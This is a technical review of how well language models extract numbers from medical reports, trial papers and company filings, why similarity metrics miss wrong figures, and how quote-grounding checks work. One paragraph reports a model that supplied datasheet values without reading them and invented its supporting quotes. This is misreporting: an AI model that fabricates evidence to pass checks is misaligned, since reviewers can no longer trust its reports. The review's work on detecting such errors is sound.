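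If the paper gives no value, the model may make one up. Gong and colleagues also cite a study of ChatGPT in which 5.2% of the data were false because the model invented outcome values it should have reported as missing.

Experiments by Kataoka and colleagues show how easily a well-meant instruction can cause this error. One of their methods asked GPT-4o for four fields at a time. When the model found no value for a field, the system asked about that field again separately, to recover values the model had overlooked.

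On ten psoriasis trials, where nearly every field had a value, this method raised accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3%. On the insomnia trials, which had many empty fields, it lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%. There, the model filled in about 97% of the fields that the human reviewers had left empty. Some of those values may have been in the papers even though the reviewers didn't need them. Still, the method had clearly lost almost all ability to answer "not found", which a test set with few empty fields would not have revealed.

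### Measurements in patient records

Recent models are very accurate when a short report contains one clearly defined measurement. Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, tested four models on three such fields, with 300 reports for each. The first was the lowest T-score in a bone density report, which measures how far a patient's bone density lies from that of a healthy young adult. The others were the largest diameter of the common bile duct in millimetres and the size of the largest lung nodule with its unit. The share of correct answers was:

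| | T-score | Bile duct diameter | Lung nodule size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.0% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled Llama 8B | 98.7% | 96.3% | 97.7% |
| o1-mini | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

For these tasks, the model had to ignore measurements from earlier scans, compare the rest and sometimes convert centimetres to millimetres. The two OpenAI models made no apparent arithmetic errors. The remaining mistakes, including those of the stronger models, mostly came from misunderstanding medical terms or the format of the reports. For example, a model would give the measurement of a different bile duct, or mistake an image series number for the size of a nodule.

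Invented values were a serious problem only for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B. In a related task, the models had to decide whether a PET scan report described any area with an SUVMax above 5. SUVMax measures how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Llama 3.1 8B invented values in 75 of the 300 cases.

The two small Llama-based models scored even lower when asked to reply with only the number. Llama's accuracy on T-scores fell from 98.7% to 37.3%. Nowroozi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any additional text, so Llama may have read the score correctly in some of those cases. GPT-5-mini and o1-mini did about as well as before.

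Other studies of single measurements found more errors. *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering* describes a test on 135 Japanese radiology reports about lung cancer, in which the model gave the correct tumour size in millimetres for 99 (73.3%). Of the 36 errors, 23 were on reports that did not mention a size, and in 22 of those the model gave a false one. Most errors therefore came from filling in a field that should have been left empty. This error could rarely occur in the bone density and nodule tests by Nowroozi and colleagues, because more than 98% of those reports contained the value.

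*A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* tested Llama 3.1 70B on 100 pathology reports from patients with bowel cancer. The model gave the correct number of lymph nodes examined in 87% of the reports and the correct number containing cancer in 90%. The two counts usually appear close together, and both help to determine the stage of the disease.

Some studies report a correlation instead of the share of correct values, which can mislead. *PHENO-RAG* covers 100 patients with liver cancer and reports the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Its best system scored 0.99 for alpha-fetoprotein, a blood marker, but 0.78 for the diameter of the tumour nodule. The measure compares the size of the errors with the spread of values between patients. Alpha-fetoprotein levels can differ between patients by a factor of a thousand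 or more, whereas nodule diameters differ far less. An error of a few units could therefore barely change the first score but greatly lower the second, so the two scores do not show which field had more wrong values.

Extraction gets harder when a record covers many visits. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to fill 61 fields per patient from German notes on 100 men who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The fields included the level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, before treatment and at four later visits. The researchers treated differences of up to 0.2 nanograms per millilitre for PSA and 14 days for dates as clinically acceptable, but reported exact matches separately.

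The reference answers came from an existing registry. The researchers only spot-checked the entries for the 90 development patients. For the ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the entries against the notes and corrected errors before scoring. Across all fields, including text and dates, the model's entries matched the reference answers in 83.6% of cases for the development patients and 83.8% for the test patients. In 8.1% and 8.6% of cases, respectively, the model and the reference gave different specific values. Dates caused many of the disagreements, partly because the notes repeated them in different forms or gave only a month and year. The notes could also give contradictory values for the same fact in different places.

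### Errors in the human answers

Some of the disagreements for the development patients were not caused by model errors. The physicist had to correct about 7.5% of the registry entries for the ten test patients. If a test used uncorrected answers with that error rate, a model that made no mistakes would score only about 92.5%.

For the development patients, the registry often lacked the date on which a doctor had assessed the patient's general fitness before treatment. Llama supplied a date in 24 such cases, and the scoring counted every one as a mismatch. Nachbar and colleagues went back to the notes and found that they contained a date in 23 of the 24 cases. Llama's date was correct in 14 cases and wrong in the other ten, so the scoring had counted 14 correct values as errors.

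This may also explain why, in the same study, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B matched the registry less often than the small model (82.2% against 83.6% for the development patients). The larger model scored lower because it filled in more of the fields that the registry had left blank, and some of those values could have been correct.

Human answers are least reliable where the document leaves room for interpretation. In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026), two people coded each of 400 German radiology reports, using categories rather than numbers, and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements. In the 300 test reports, individual coders agreed with the settled answer in 98.4% of cases on where the cancer had spread, but in only 86.0% on whether it had responded to treatment. The best model scored 97.6% and 78.3%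 on these two fields. A study that used a single coder's answers as its reference would mix that person's errors with the model's, particularly on treatment response.

Studies of published trials have similar problems. In the sepsis study, the researchers corrected the human answers whenever scoring revealed a mistake. Even so, the two people who judged the models' outcome values agreed on whether there was an error in only 76% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, before a third person resolved their disagreements. Some of the reference answers that Kataoka and colleagues used had been requested from the trials' authors and were not in the papers. No model could have extracted these answers, so the system's accuracy on the information in the papers was somewhat higher than its score.

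### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The samples are often very small. The o3 result rests on five trials and the Claude 2 result on ten. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro together on only eight studies. Each study had 48 fields, for a total of 384, but a confusing table in one paper can cause errors in a dozen fields at once. The number of papers is therefore a better guide to a result's precision than the number of fields.

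Most of the models are also old. The sepsis study appeared in April 2026, but the researchers had run the models in May and June 2024. None of the accuracy figures in this section come from Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, the strongest models in the tests on company filings. Current models probably omit less than the 2024 models did. It is less clear how much they have improved at choosing between similar results, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash still made such errors in 2026.

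Studies also differ in what they count as correct. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on 24 public health studies and scored the same answers in two ways. Of the 173 entries, 42% were fully accurate, but reviewers considered 68% acceptable, meaning that a human extractor might reasonably have written them. For the field describing the participants and their numbers, 24% were accurate and 67% acceptable. A minor omission may be harmless in a description of who took part, but an error in the number of patients in an arm affects any calculation that uses it.

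## Why similarity scores miss wrong numbers, and how to compare numbers instead

Software usually checks an extracted value by comparing it with a reference answer or the source text. Exact comparison is too strict for text, since two people can describe the same group of patients in different words, so many evaluations score how close two passages are in meaning. These scores work badly for numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the widely used BERTScore gave a similarity of 0.97 out of 1 to two sentences that differed only in whether revenue rose 2% or 20%.

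### Embeddings, cosine similarity and BERTScore

An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred to several thousand, that a model computes for a piece of text. Training pushes the model to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

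cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. Two arrows that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

The simplest similarity score uses one embedding per passage, whereas BERTScore compares passages token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore for machine translations and image captions, because older metrics mostly counted shared words. When the reference was "people like foreign cars", those metrics scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore agreed with human judgements better than existing metrics did on the output of 363 systems.

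The calculation starts with BERT, an early language model, or one of its relatives. The model computes an embedding for every token, taking the surrounding words into account. If the reference x has tokens xᵢ and the candidate y has tokens yⱼ, then

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens. For the recall R, the software finds the most similar candidate token for each reference token and averages these similarities. The precision P comes from the same search in the other direction, and F combines the two.

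### Why a wrong number barely lowers the score

Averaging dilutes an error in any single token. Suppose two 20-token sentences differ only in one number, that token's similarity is 0.8, and every other token's is 1. Then R and P are both (19 × 1 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.99, and so is F. In practice, changing a number also slightly changes the embeddings of the words around it, but the number still contributes only a twentieth of the average. *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) describes the same weakness in ColBERT, a search method with the same matching step. A condition such as "over 500 GB" takes up one or two tokens, and good matches among the other words outweigh a mismatch there.

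Giving numbers more weight has limited benefit. BERTScore has an optional setting that makes rare tokens count more. If the number in the 20-token example had five times the weight of each other token, the score would still be 23/24, or 0.96. Extra weight would also lower the score of a correct number written in a different format. Fujimaki and Kato improved a search model's results by training it to amplify the number tokens that matter to a query. They also had to train the embeddings to reflect the size of numbers, because amplifying a token does not fix an embedding that represents its size poorly.

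BERTScore compares numbers poorly partly because of how models split them. Huang and colleagues show that BERT's tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, turns "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", so no single token stands for the whole value. BERTScore then matches each token with the one most similar to it, and a shared digit can be enough for a match. Huang and colleagues compare three sentences in which revenue increased by 3.56%, 4% and 40%. BERTScore gives the first two a similarity of 0.9639 and the last two 0.9764, so the pair with the tenfold difference scores higher. They attribute this to the match between "4" and "40". The extra tokens in "3.56" probably matter too, because they have no good counterpart in "4".

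The matching step also lets a token pair with an identical one anywhere in the other sentence. Swapping the two numbers in "revenue was 48,210 and cost of sales was 30,140" leaves every token with an identical match, so only the context in the embeddings can lower the score. The score could therefore stay close to 1 even though both numbers are attached to the wrong item.

The position of a changed digit affects an embedding far less than it affects the number's value. In 0.4271, raising the first decimal digit by one changes the value a thousand times as much as raising the fourth by one. In *MoMaTune*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of edit to records from a physics dataset and measured how far the embedding of the whole record moved. With an ordinary model of 1.5 billion parameters, changing the first digit moved the embedding only 2.08 times as far as changing the fourth.

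### What tests of numbers found

*FinNuE* is a set of sentences from social media, financial news and company filings in which Huang and colleagues changed one number at a time. Some changes were random, while others followed rules, such as adding a zero or altering the last digit. One test checked whether BERTScore rated the variant with the closest number as more similar to the original than the variant with the farthest. Another took two unrelated sentences, paired each with its variant, and checked whether the pair with the smaller change got the higher similarity score. Guessing would get 50% of the rankings right. The table gives the share of correct rankings for two versions of BERT, one of them trained further on financial text.

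| | Random changes | Rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closest against farthest, same sentence | 92% | 83–84% |
| Smaller against larger change, different sentences | 67–68% | 48–49% |

The first test is easy because it compares the two extremes, yet BERTScore still fails it in 8% to 17% of cases. The near-chance result in the second test may slightly understate BERTScore's performance. Huang and colleagues measure a change as the absolute difference between two numbers, so going from 1 to 2 counts as a smaller change than going from 1,000 to 1,002. They also read "15M" as 15, so rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion would count as a large change, although the amount is the same.

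Newer embedding models have similar trouble. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 questions with two answers each. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company, and the answers give an investor's stake as 20% and as 5%. A model passes if the embedding of the question is closer to the correct answer. The average accuracy of 13 models was 0.54, against 0.5 for guessing, but it depended on how the numbers were written:

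| Format | Example | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenths below one | 0.8 | 62% | 74% |
| Percentage | 8% | 60% | 70% |
| One-digit integer | 8 | 56% | 63% |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51% | 54% |
| Four-digit integer | 3035 | 50% | 52% |
| Integer with comma | 3,035 | 51% | 53% |

Most figures in financial tables resemble those in the last row. Surrounding text makes numbers even harder to tell apart. When Deng and colleagues embedded a sentence about a shareholding with each number from 1 to 1,000, the similarity between neighbouring numbers was close to 1, whereas the similarities were lower and more varied without the sentence. The questions in EmbedNum-1K ask whether a number is above or below a threshold, which is harder than recognising that two numbers are equal, so the accuracy figures do not carry over directly to checking extracted values.

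Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested equality and distance more directly, using phrases such as "5 meters". Across 24 models, the similarity scores put pairs of measurements in the right order 68% of the time, and the best model reached 75%. The two models they examined most closely both rated 2.5 kilograms as more similar to 7.5 kilograms than to 3 kilograms, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both end in ".5".

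To test that explanation, Opitz and Michail took 100 random numbers and compared each pair by embedding, value and spelling. They measured spelling by counting the edits, in characters or tokens, needed to turn one number into the other. For 19 of the 24 models, embedding similarity followed spelling more closely than value. That makes it a poor check on copied numbers. If the source gives "48,210" in thousands of dollars, the incorrect "48,120" differs from it in only two characters, while the correct "$48.2 million" looks quite different.

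### Better embeddings still give no pass mark

Embeddings do contain some information about how large a number is. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) found that BERT and a math version of Qwen2.5 both represent the numbers 1 to 9 in order, although digits and number words lie in separate regions. In tests by Deng and colleagues, embedding models built from large language models scored 56% on average, compared with 51% for smaller BERT-type models, and nearly all of the gain came from short numbers. Opitz and Michail found no such benefit from larger models. In their ranking test, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3's embedding model scored 68.8% and the 0.6-billion version scored 69.4%.

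Training on tables has a larger effect. In *TabEmbed*, Qiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained embedding models to match table rows with requests such as "price less than 50.25". They then measured the similarity between conditions like "revenue greater than 500" and a series of rising values. Before training, similarity often had almost no correlation with whether a value met the condition. Afterwards, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in many cases. Numerical requests remained the hardest, with a search score of 46 out of 100, compared with 85 for requests about categories. Lyu and colleagues also got a clear improvement by training on numerical records, after which changing the first digit moved the embedding 17.82 times as far as changing the fourth.

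Ranking numbers better than chance is useful for search, where a person looks through the top results, but a check has to accept or reject each value, so it needs a pass mark. In the *FinNuE* example, no pass mark works. The figure 4% is a correct rounding of 3.56%, while 40% is ten times too large, yet 40% gets the higher similarity score (0.9764, compared with 0.9639 for 4%). Any pass mark low enough to accept the correct rounding would therefore also accept the error.

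A mismatched token also lowers the score less in a longer text. If one token has a similarity of 0.8 and the rest match exactly, the score is 0.96 for a five-token entry but 0.998 for a 100-token paragraph, so a single pass mark would be strict for the entry and meaningless for the paragraph. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues spread out BERTScore's narrow range of values by subtracting the average score b of random sentence pairs and dividing by 1 − b. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their order. Opitz and Michail tried to learn better weights for the entries of each embedding, which raised ranking accuracy on new examples only from 66.9% to 68.4%.

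### Models that judge whether a text supports a claim

Text-entailment models come closer to checking, because they decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Early ones also handled numbers poorly. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) tested nine of them on claims about quantities, and on average they did no better than always giving the most common answer. *NumPert* (2025) found that much newer language models were still highly vulnerable to edited numbers.

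Training models on claims with altered numbers can make them much better at detecting wrong numbers. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) changed the numbers in true claims to make the claims false. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on ordinary claims labelled only 5.6% to 12.5% of the altered claims as false, depending on the kind of change. After training that included altered numbers, it labelled 96% to 100% as false. GPT-5.4 Pro, without special training, averaged 74%, but most of its errors were on claims in which "#" symbols replaced the number. When a random number replaced the original, it was right 90% of the time.

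The specially trained model had not learned to compare numbers in general. Aarnes and Setty next tested it on unaltered claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia in which a number had changed. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of "more than $25 million", and it did worse on this test than the original model. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to about 98% on each. A user would still not know which kinds of comparison the training had left out.

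Ordinary code can compare numbers without these gaps if its rules are correct. In 2019, Ravichander and colleagues built a simple system that extracted quantities and compared them by rule. It scored 24.2% higher than the best entailment model on the numerical tests and 8.1% lower on the verbal ones. Recent extraction studies also compare numbers by rule. *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements* (2025) uses exact matching for numbers and cosine similarity for descriptions. Ferguson and colleagues set a separate rule for each field. In a loan agreement, for example, the identifier must match exactly, the borrower's name may vary in form, and the amount may differ within a tolerance.

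### Comparing two numbers step by step

A program can compare two printed numbers as follows:

1. Separate each entry into its digits, any minus sign or brackets, its unit and its scale word. Treat "not found" as equal only to "not found", never to zero.
2. Remove the thousands separators. "48,210" means forty-eight thousand in an English report but can mean 48.21 in a German one, so use the convention of the whole document.
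3. Set the sign, treating brackets around a financial amount like a minus sign, which may stand before or after the number.
4. Multiply by the scale, which may stand beside the number ("million") or in the table heading ("in thousands of dollars"). Turn percentages into fractions on both sides or on neither.
5. Compare the units and signs. Convert units that have a fixed ratio, such as grams and milligrams. Reject dollars against euros, and a rise of 8.7% against a fall of 8.7%.
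6. Work out how precisely each number is printed. With scale s and d digits after the decimal point, the last printed digit is worth u = s × 10⁻ᵈ.
7. Compare the values. If both have the same u, require them to be equal. Otherwise, accept a difference of up to half the larger u.

The tolerance in the last step follows from rounding. A company that writes "$48.2 million" has rounded to the nearest 0.1 million, so the exact amount can be up to 0.05 million higher or lower. If the difference is larger, the two figures cannot be roundings of the same amount. A difference of exactly 0.05 million should pass, because conventions for rounding a final 5 vary. The program should use decimal arithmetic, since the usual binary format cannot store 48.2 exactly, and the resulting error can change the outcome in such borderline cases.

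Four comparisons based on the income table, in dollars, show how the rule works:

| First number | Second number | Difference | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,210 thousand | $48.2 million | 10,000 | 50,000 | match |
| 48,210 thousand | 48,120 thousand | 90,000 | 0 | no match |
| 48,120 thousand | $48.2 million | 80,000 | 50,000 | no match |
| 48,120 thousand | $48 million | 120,000 | 500,000 | match |

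The first number in the last two rows is the miscopied revenue. The program catches the error against "$48.2 million" but not against "$48 million", which is not precise enough to reveal it. A check should therefore use the most precise version of a figure that the document contains. The program's rule also handles the *FinNuE* sentences correctly, accepting 3.56% against 4% and rejecting 4% against 40%.

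The precision of a printed number is sometimes unclear. For example, "$50 million" may be rounded to the nearest million or to the nearest ten million. XBRL avoids this problem because each tagged number can include its precision, and in a table the heading usually shows it. If the scale or unit is missing, the program should abstain, because assuming that a bare "48,210" is in thousands could hide the error it is meant to catch.

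Exact equality is enough when the task is to copy a figure as printed. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* standardises dates and spaces, then allows no numerical tolerance. That rule would wrongly reject 48,210,000 against a reference answer of 48,200,000 taken from the text, so it suits test sets where every reference answer has the same precision as the requested field.

### How a percentage tolerance hides errors

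Many evaluations accept any value within a fixed percentage of the reference answer. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026), a study of extraction from farming research, gives full credit to any number within 2%. If the correct revenue is 48,210, that rule accepts everything from 47,246 to 49,174, including the miscopied 48,120, which is 0.19% off. It also accepts the binding error for Exxon Mobil's current debt, 4,892 instead of 4,955.

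The study also gives half credit to a number that matches the correct value once the decimal point is removed from both. Entering 1.95% instead of 19.5% in the trial example would earn 0.5, and two such errors would raise the total as much as one correct value. Partial credit can help researchers see what kind of mistake a system makes, but it makes the average score overstate how many values are right.

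A tighter percentage tolerance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the correct value is 48,210, the 0.05% tolerance in *LEDGER* would reject 48,120 but accept 48,201, which has the last two digits swapped. In medical data, small counts need no tolerance. A 5% tolerance would accept 22 or 24 events in place of 23, and the per-protocol rate of 20.2% in place of 19.5%. A percentage tolerance makes more sense for values read off a plot. Sums of rounded figures need a somewhat wider tolerance than single values because the rounding errors add up.

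When two numbers do not match, the relation between them often suggests the cause. A round factor, such as 1,000, can indicate a scale error, and a ratio of −1 can indicate a lost minus sign. Swapping two digits of a whole number always changes it by a multiple of 9, as in 48,210 − 48,120 = 90, but so does one in nine random errors. Binding errors, such as taking a number from the wrong column, leave no such pattern because the number is an exact copy of another cell.

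## Tracing each number to its place in the source

A checker can't detect a binding error from the digits alone and has to look at where the number appeared on the page. Source grounding makes this possible by storing the position of every extracted value.

### From quote to position

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Software converts the document to text and keeps the pages separate.
2. The model returns the value, its unit and scale, the page number and a quote copied word for word from that page. For revenue in 2025, it might return 48,210, thousands of dollars, page 41 and "Revenue 48,210 44,350".
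3. Code confirms that the model received page 41 and searches its text for the quote.
4. Code confirms that 48,210 is one of the numbers in the quote.
5. Code stores the start and end of the number, counted in characters from the beginning of the text. These two positions are called offsets.

If step 3 or 4 fails, the software rejects the value or passes it to a person.

Code works out the offsets because models are bad at counting characters. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), a study of models that find names in text, reports that they usually picked the right words but gave slightly wrong positions. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026) therefore asks the model only for the words and for which occurrence it means, such as the second. Code then searches the source for those words with increasingly tolerant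 rules, the last of which ignores punctuation.

It matters which occurrence of a number the model cites, because the same number can appear in several places. In a long financial document analysed in *Beyond Top-K* (2026), each distinct number appeared 3.7 times on average. A longer quote usually identifies the occurrence. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which checks numbers in scientific papers, requires a quote of at least eight consecutive words that include the number. That rule suits running text but not short table rows. The revenue row of the income table, for example, has only three words and numbers in total.

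Step 4 has to match the entire number, since a plain text search would find 8,210 inside 48,210. It also has to allow for different ways of writing the same value, and each allowance makes a chance match more likely. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026), a collection of solar cell measurements, skips the quote and searches the whole source paper for the number. It accepts an extracted 21.3% if the source contains 21.30, 0.213 or 21%. An invented efficiency of 21.3% would therefore pass if the source mentioned a humidity of 21%.

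A correct value does not prove that the model read the document. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a model that gave the right values from datasheets for electronic components without opening any of them. A setting that enforced the output format had blocked its reading tools, but it filled in the values anyway and invented the source text. A comparison of values alone counted this as a success. Ye and Lin found the problem in a log of tool calls, but searching the datasheets for the invented quotes would probably have exposed it too.

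### Exact, normalised and fuzzy matching

Exact matching accepts a quote only if every character is the same as in the source. This rejects some genuine quotes, because converting a PDF to text can add line breaks or double spaces. Normalised matching ignores such differences, and often ignores differences in capitalisation and the shape of quotation marks too.

How much this helps depends on the model. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the quotes that models gave when answering medical questions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% of the quotes matched the source exactly and another 23.9% matched after normalisation. For Claude Opus 5, 99.5% matched exactly.

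Normalisation should not change the numbers. Removing punctuation turns both 19.5 and 1.95 into 195, though it is harmless in the names of plants. Deleting all spaces would join the two revenue figures into one string, so reducing each run of spaces to a single space is safer.

Models also shorten quotes with an ellipsis. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) accept such a quote only if every fragment appears word for word and in the right order. This check is too loose for tables. "Revenue … 18,070" would pass because 18,070 appears below "Revenue" in the income table, even though it is the gross profit. Requiring all fragments to come from the same row would prevent this error.

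Fuzzy matching accepts a passage if enough of its words agree with the quote. LangExtract, an open-source library from Google, uses it when stricter methods fail. Goel and Kiraly (2025), in *Introducing LangExtract*, explain that the library maps every extraction to its character offsets and highlights it in the original text. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to a version in another programming language that follows the same matching rules, lists four possible results:

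| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact | The words appear in the source in an unbroken run, ignoring capitals |
| Lesser | Only the opening words of the extraction appear in the source |
| Fuzzy | A similar passage appears, with at least 75% of the words by default |
| Not found | No passage is similar enough |

The 75% rule can accept a quote with wrong digits. Suppose the source text reads "Revenue for the year ended 31 December 2025 was 48,210" and the model's quote has 48,120 instead. Nine of the ten words match, so the quote passes. If the model also wrote 2024 instead of 2025, the quote would still pass with 80% of its words matching. As with BERTScore, the matching words outweigh the wrong number, and they outweigh it more in a longer quote.

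The "lesser" result can also be misleading. If the model returns "Revenue 48,120", the software may match and highlight only "Revenue". For numbers, a system should therefore accept only exact matches or compare the number again with the text at the stored position. The guide recommends this comparison for anything that must be word for word.

LangExtract also lets the model attach attributes to an extraction, and the guide describes these as untrusted. If the extraction is "48,210" and the year is an attribute, only the number gets a position in the source, so the year can be wrong even when the number is highlighted correctly.

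Even a correct position can point to the wrong text if two programs count differently. The original library counts characters, while the version in the guide counts bytes, the units in which computers store text. A euro sign takes up three bytes, so a program that read the byte positions of the number in "€48,210" as character positions would display ",210".

### A second check on the name of the figure

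*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) combines quote matching with a test of the label. The system builds a ledger of facts from company filings for later calculations. Ordinary code reads the tables, and a language model extracts facts, each with a quote, from the running text.

The first stage searches for the quote in the passage of about 3,000 characters that the model read. It tries an exact match, then a match that ignores spacing. If both fail, it searches for just the longest number in the quote. As a last resort, it accepts a stretch of text that contains more than 55% of the quote's words. The second stage checks the name that the model gave the figure. At least 30% of its main words, excluding common financial words such as "net" and "total", must appear in the passage.

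This catches a real number with an invented name, but not a swap between two real names. If a passage discusses both revenue and gross profit, a gross profit of 18,070 labelled as revenue would pass both stages. Agand also says the second stage confirms the entity and period, but the published formula tests neither.

The two stages rejected 754 of the 2,541 facts that the model proposed, or 29.7%. Agand does not report how many of the rejected facts were correct, so many of the rejections could be mistakes. Of the 3,065 facts in the finished ledger, 74.5% matched exactly, 24.5% matched partially (on the number alone, according to the matching rules) and 1.1% had fuzzy matches. But 1,278 of those facts came from the code that reads tables. If all of them matched exactly, only 56% of the model's own facts did, and 42% matched on the number alone.

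### Boxes on scanned pages

OCR software can return each word on a scanned page along with the coordinates of the rectangle around it. Once code has found the quote in the OCR text, it uses the coordinates of the matching words to highlight them on the scan.

This search compares the quote with the OCR text, not the page itself. If the OCR software misreads 48,210 as 48,120, the model copies 48,120 and the quote still matches. A reviewer who sees the box on the original image can notice the error.

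Some models read page images directly and can return the coordinates themselves, but they often point to the wrong place. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs and had them draw a box around the evidence for each answer. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, gave both a correct answer and suitable evidence for 76.0% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but 59.0 when the evidence also had to be right. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the scores were 85.9 and 17.5. These gaps are partly due to the scoring, because only the answer score gives partial credit.

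Badly drawn boxes caused only 1% to 5% of the failures. In 35% to 52% of them, the model cited the wrong page or the wrong part of a page, and most of the rest were wrong answers. A system that rejected every value with a wrong box would therefore lose many correct values. The system can avoid this problem by finding the box from a quote, because the model then only has to copy text.

### What quote checks catch and miss in company filings

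Nandula's benchmark, Filing-Evidence (November 2026), measures how well quote checks work for financial figures. Its 1,000 questions come from 90 annual and quarterly reports by 45 companies. For each question, the model received three pages in random order: usually the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and an unrelated one from the same set of filings.

Nandula tested ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. An answer counted as correct only if it passed all four automatic tests and matched the answer key. In the plain setup, each model answered once. In a second setup, a model whose answer failed a test was told which test it failed and tried again. Five of the models also ran in a reasoning mode, working through the problem before answering.

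The table gives the accuracy on the 875 answerable questions. It also gives the number of false accepts per 1,000 answers, counting only wrong values for answerable questions:

| Model | Accuracy, plain | False accepts, plain | False accepts, with retry | False accepts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.4% | 112 | 118 | 56 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 73.3% | 64 | 72 | 38 |
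| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 70.9% | 110 | 111 | 61 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 66.7% | 77 | 86 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.4% | 117 | 134 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 102 | 124 | – |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 151 | 167 | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% | 105 | 105 | 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 70 | 70 | – |

In the plain setup, the checks accepted 5,293 correct values and 944 wrong ones across the ten models, plus 73 invented figures for questions that had no answer. About one accepted value in six was therefore wrong, though for Qwen3.5-9B it was about one in twenty.

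Of the 944 wrong values, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from the right line but the wrong column or period, and 13% were for the wrong item. Fixed rules in the scoring software assigned these categories, and a planned manual review of them did not take place. Pages that don't state their units explain little of the scale and unit errors. Excluding the 30 questions that relied on such pages only lowers the share of these errors from 57% to 54%.

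The Bank of America answer shows how a wrong column gets through. Qwen3.5-9B quoted this line:

"Net change in derivatives (1,496) 636 (2,874) 3,145"

It then returned the third figure instead of the fourth. The headings for the four columns are elsewhere on the page, so no check of this line alone could catch the error.

Reasoning reduced false accepts for all five models that offered it, and the reduction was statistically significant for four. It also made the models generate 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 74.6%, largely because it hit the length limit on 180 questions and gave no usable answer to 88 of them.

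### Why retries do not remove false accepts

Asking the model to try again after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. Retrying never reduced the number of false accepts, and significantly increased it for Ministral-3-8B, Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Retrying could not have reduced the number of false accepts, because the software retried only answers that had failed a check, and a false accept has passed every check. Retrying can increase the number when the first answer was wrong and its quote failed. On the second attempt, the model can keep the wrong value and find a real line that contains it, or switch to another wrong figure with a quote that passes.

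Values accepted after a retry deserve less trust than those accepted on the first attempt. For the four models with a significant increase, retries added 116 correct values and 64 wrong ones. That makes 36% of the added values wrong, compared with 17% of the values that the checks accepted from the same models on the first attempt. A system that uses retries should record which values needed one and check those more closely.

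### When a genuine quote does not support the value

Two studies from 2026 examined whether genuine quotes support the values models extract from them, with very different results. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, describes 5.5 million records that a model extracted from short encyclopaedia entries in Chinese. The records cover traits of plants, aquatic species and exotic pets, such as water temperature or growth rate. Wang checked 100 records by hand, and the quote supported the value in every one. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be as low as 96.3%.

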